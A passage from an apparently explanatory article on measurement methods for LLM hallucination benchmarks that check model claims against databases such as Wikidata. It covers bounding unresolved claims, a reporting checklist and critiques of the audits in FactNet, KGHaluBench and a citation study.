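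Claims that the checkers couldn't resolve need similar treatment. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 accepted claims checked for each model remain unresolved and the estimates above count them as true. In the worst case for Model A, all of its unresolved claims are false and all of Model B's are true, which would reduce Model A's lead from 2.2 points to 1.3. The opposite case would raise the lead to 3.2. Neither figure includes sampling error.

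The evaluator should also repeat the comparison with other reasonable choices, such as a different matching threshold or a newer copy of the database. In the citation study, changing the threshold alone changed the ranking. If two models swap places whenever one of these choices changes, the evaluator should report them as tied.

### A reporting checklist

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Database | Its name, version and download date, and the date for which answers had to be correct |
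| Coverage | The estimated share of relevant entities with a record, and any entities the test left out |
| Matching | The rule and threshold, the estimated share of wrong and missed links, and the results at another threshold |
| Claims not found | Their number for each model, how the test counts them, and the rates if all were true or all false |
| Audit | How the sample was drawn, the number of flagged and accepted claims checked for each model, the evidence used, and how often the checkers agreed |
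| Rates | Raw and corrected rates with their denominators, and intervals for each model and each difference |

Similarly, producers of British official statistics must explain the strengths and limitations of their data alongside the figures, under their code of practice. The ONS recommends reporting the precision and recall of links between records, and Statistics NZ asks agencies in its guide to assess both the source and its new use. Under British guidance, agencies can also match the effort to what users need. The developers of a small test might therefore publish only the raw rates and a clear warning, while a leaderboard that companies use to choose models should have an audit.

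Recent benchmark papers already cover parts of the checklist. *FactNet* gives the date of its copies of Wikidata and Wikipedia. Topaz and colleagues give their similarity threshold, name their four indexes, and explain how they count titles that are missing from all four.

The audit is the weakest part of these studies. The human checks in *FactNet* and *KGHaluBench* didn't cover whether Wikidata itself was right, so they can't show how often its errors cause false alarms. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* comes closer. It reports hallucination rates at two thresholds and checks both accepted and rejected citations, but it doesn't use those checks to correct its main rate.
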